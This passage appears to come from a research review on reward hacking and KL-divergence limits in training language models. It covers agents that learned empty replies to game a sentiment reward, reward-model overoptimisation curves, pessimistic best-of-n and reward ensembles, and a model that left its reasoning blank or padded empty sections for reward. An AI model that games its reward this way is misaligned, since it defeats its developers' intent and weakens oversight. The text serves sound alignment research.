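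They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised agent does, but the results then don't show how often training produces such an agent.

The remaining agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are short enough that many fit into one episode. If a spoken exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 10, four silent exchanges earn 2 in the space where one delighted reply earns at most 1. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch or for making sure that every reply was empty, but the agent still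 used almost all of it to move towards silence.

As in the theorem's proof, most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, in the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent uses little of the divergence budget.

Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First one judged better | First one judged more complex or unpredictable |
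|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

They also retrained agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the 10-nat agent's average allowance for diverging from Mixtral, from about 0.04 to 0.02 nats per token. Even so, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence, not divergence per token.

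The experiment supports most of the argument behind the theorem, since the agent amplified a simple behaviour that Mixtral had not ruled out. The evidence that people would not behave this way is indirect, because nobody measured how often real teachers stay silent. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the model it is compared with would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats away from the humans, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

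The experiment does not test the theorem's link between near-maximal reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for other reasons and happened to earn high reward here. The theorem allows agents to wait for an unprecedented event before changing their behaviour, but these agents changed theirs at the beginning of the episode.

### How much optimisation a learned reward can take

Anyone who reads the transcripts can see what is wrong with the sentiment reward. Developers more often use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its errors are harder to spot. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard for such a reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They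 had it choose between answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict its choices. They optimised a language model for the reward from one of these other models and tracked its score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which they treated as the true reward.

The true reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward then followed these curves:

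- for best-of-n, d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats and lose its entire gain by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to an n of 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to an n of 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models made the decline milder. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but exploited the reward model no more than smaller ones did.

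In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. Training settled at a smaller divergence, as if the researchers had stopped it early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the other.

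*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits these too. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training under a KL constraint with a method that has no base policy to stay close to. The constrained training remained stable. Without the constraint, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at a divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. An amount of divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another of the same family.

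The right budget also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

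where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. The gain then cannot exceed about 3.6σ, and a budget above 6.4 nats does not raise this ceiling but leaves more room to exploit the reward model's errors. To double the useful budget, developers would need roughly 600 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M itself fitted almost as well in some tests. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a language model to maximize the reward. They also assumed that rewards are normally distributed, which leaves out the rare, extremely bad outcomes that a KL limit is meant to prevent.

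A small reported divergence can be misleading. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal question-answering model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent at training step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45. Meanwhile, its style came to look more like a lawyer's and its training reward rose. The KL divergence in the training log was still only about 0.007. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.007 nats over a whole answer could change accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points, so the figure is presumably an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, it would add up to about 2 nats. Cohen and colleagues warn against confusing divergence per token with total divergence.

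### Choosing cautiously among samples

Researchers can use best-of-n to test pessimism without retraining the language model, because they only need to change how they select an answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that ordinary best-of-n can get worse once n is too large. Their alternative samples many answers and accepts one at random, and an answer is more likely to be accepted the further its reward exceeds a calculated threshold. This approximates the best trade-off between reward and the chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

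The method's guarantee depends on ε, the reward model's typical error on the base policy's own answers, and C, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of an ideal policy from the base policy. The method falls short of the ideal policy by at most ε√C, ignoring a constant factor, and no method can guarantee a better rate. If 1 per cent of the base policy's answers are correct and the ideal policy always gives one of them, C is 100, so an ε of 0.01 limits the shortfall to about 0.1. If only one answer in 10,000 is correct, the limit rises to about 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A large improvement is therefore guaranteed only where the base policy already succeeds reasonably often.

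Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). With up to 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised it by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but Huang and colleagues say many of the differences were not statistically significant. The results for the pessimistic method use the best setting they found for the strength of the pessimism.

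Adam Block, one of the method's designers, later co-wrote a paper that calls it too conservative. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that staying close to the base policy penalises all unusual answers, including good ones that the reward model judges correctly. Their method, called caution, instead lowers the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar to the reward model:

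1. They sample ordinary answers from the language model.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of these answers.
3. For a new answer, they measure the small network's prediction error, which tends to be larger when the answer is unlike those it was trained on.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and choose the answer with the highest result.

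They tested caution with a language model of 3 billion parameters and up to 512 samples per question. The small network saw only answers to GSM8K questions during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of samples and then at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
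| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and improved the best result. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked better. The penalty limited the damage there but did not make the reward model useful.

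Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and with caution it fell to 996th, but the answer also lacked the required format for the final number. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. An unfamiliar answer may well be wrong in tests like these, but it would be less likely to be wrong in a task that calls for a new kind of solution.

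Caution also benefits from a limit built into the best-of-512 sampling that Yu and colleagues use. This sampling can make no answer more than 512 times as likely as it is under the base policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most about 5.2 nats. The results therefore don't show that a penalty on unfamiliar answers could replace a limit on divergence when a model trains for reward over many steps.

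### Pessimistic reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons often disagree about unusual answers, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses such uncertainty when it trains the language model itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the usual ways of combining the scores pessimistically:

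effective reward = −τ × log(average of e^(−reward/τ))

When τ is very large, the effective reward is the plain average of the group's scores. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. Suppose three reward models all give one answer 0.6, and give a second answer 1.2, 1.2 and 0. The second answer has the higher average, 0.8, but with τ at 0.5 its effective reward is 0.47, so the first answer ranks higher with 0.6.

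This works only if at least one of the reward models penalizes the problem. If all three have learned to reward legal jargon, even the lowest score will be too high. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors state in the subtitle of a 2023 paper, which Yu and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model to be pessimistic in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They repeatedly used best-of-n to find answers with high scores, then lowered those scores relative to those of ordinary answers, while still requiring the model to predict people's recorded choices. On summarising online posts, best-of-n with the new reward model beat the human-written summary 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent. They also trained a language model on this reward without a KL penalty. It moved far from the base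 policy and still performed well, which supports their view that a KL penalty can exclude good policies. However, their guarantee covers only comparisons with policies whose answers are well represented in the recorded data.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), more caution at one stage of training appeared to do harm at the next. The researchers first trained a model on comparisons with one of three levels of conservatism, then trained it to maximize a learned reward. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31 at the lowest level to 43 at the middle level and 146 at the highest. But three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The supposed cause, a loss of variety in the most conservative model's answers, was also barely visible before the second stage. The result is therefore weak evidence against conservative training.

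### The KL penalty in recent training recipes

Language model training methods published in 2025 varied in whether they used a KL limit, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in that year's version of their paper that all cutting-edge models were tuned under one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a simple rule that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

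Removing the penalty often has little effect on the trained task. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested a model of 1.7 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks and reports an average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with the penalty and 54.0 per cent without it. *APO* (2025) trained a model that takes images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and was ahead for most of the training, but its reasoning later deteriorated. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the difference to forgetting.

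Other projects found stronger reasons to keep the penalty. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the penalty's strength had little effect on mathematics, which the model was trained on, but a large effect on programming tasks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a strength of just 0.0001 prevented this.

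A penalty that small can stabilise training, but it does not meaningfully limit behaviour. At 0.0001 per nat, one extra point of reward offsets up to 10,000 nats of divergence. The model in the same project also earned reward in unintended ways. It sometimes left its reasoning section blank and went straight to the answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, it produced extra empty sections instead of more reasoning.

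These comparisons measure accuracy, stability and forgetting, so they provide little evidence about the rare harms that the proofs address. If 3,000 test answers contain no example of some harmful behaviour, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A checkable reward removes one source of error, but it covers only what the program checks. A correct final answer earns full reward even if the model reached it in a way its developers would not want. Published recipes for open models also do not show how developers train their closed ones.

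Researchers have also changed what the penalty measures. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, uses a KL penalty to keep the model from suddenly learning to stop too early, and replaces the reference model with the current one at regular intervals. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that such resets lead to policies on which the reward model is more accurate. Their method favours policies whose reward changes little when the network's parameters change slightly, and it outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments.

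With resets, the model stays close to the previous round's model in each round of training, but over many rounds it can drift far from the original imitation of humans. If an answer becomes three times as likely in each round, it is about 59,000 times as likely after ten rounds. An answer that the original model would have given once in a million times would then appear about 6 per cent of the time.
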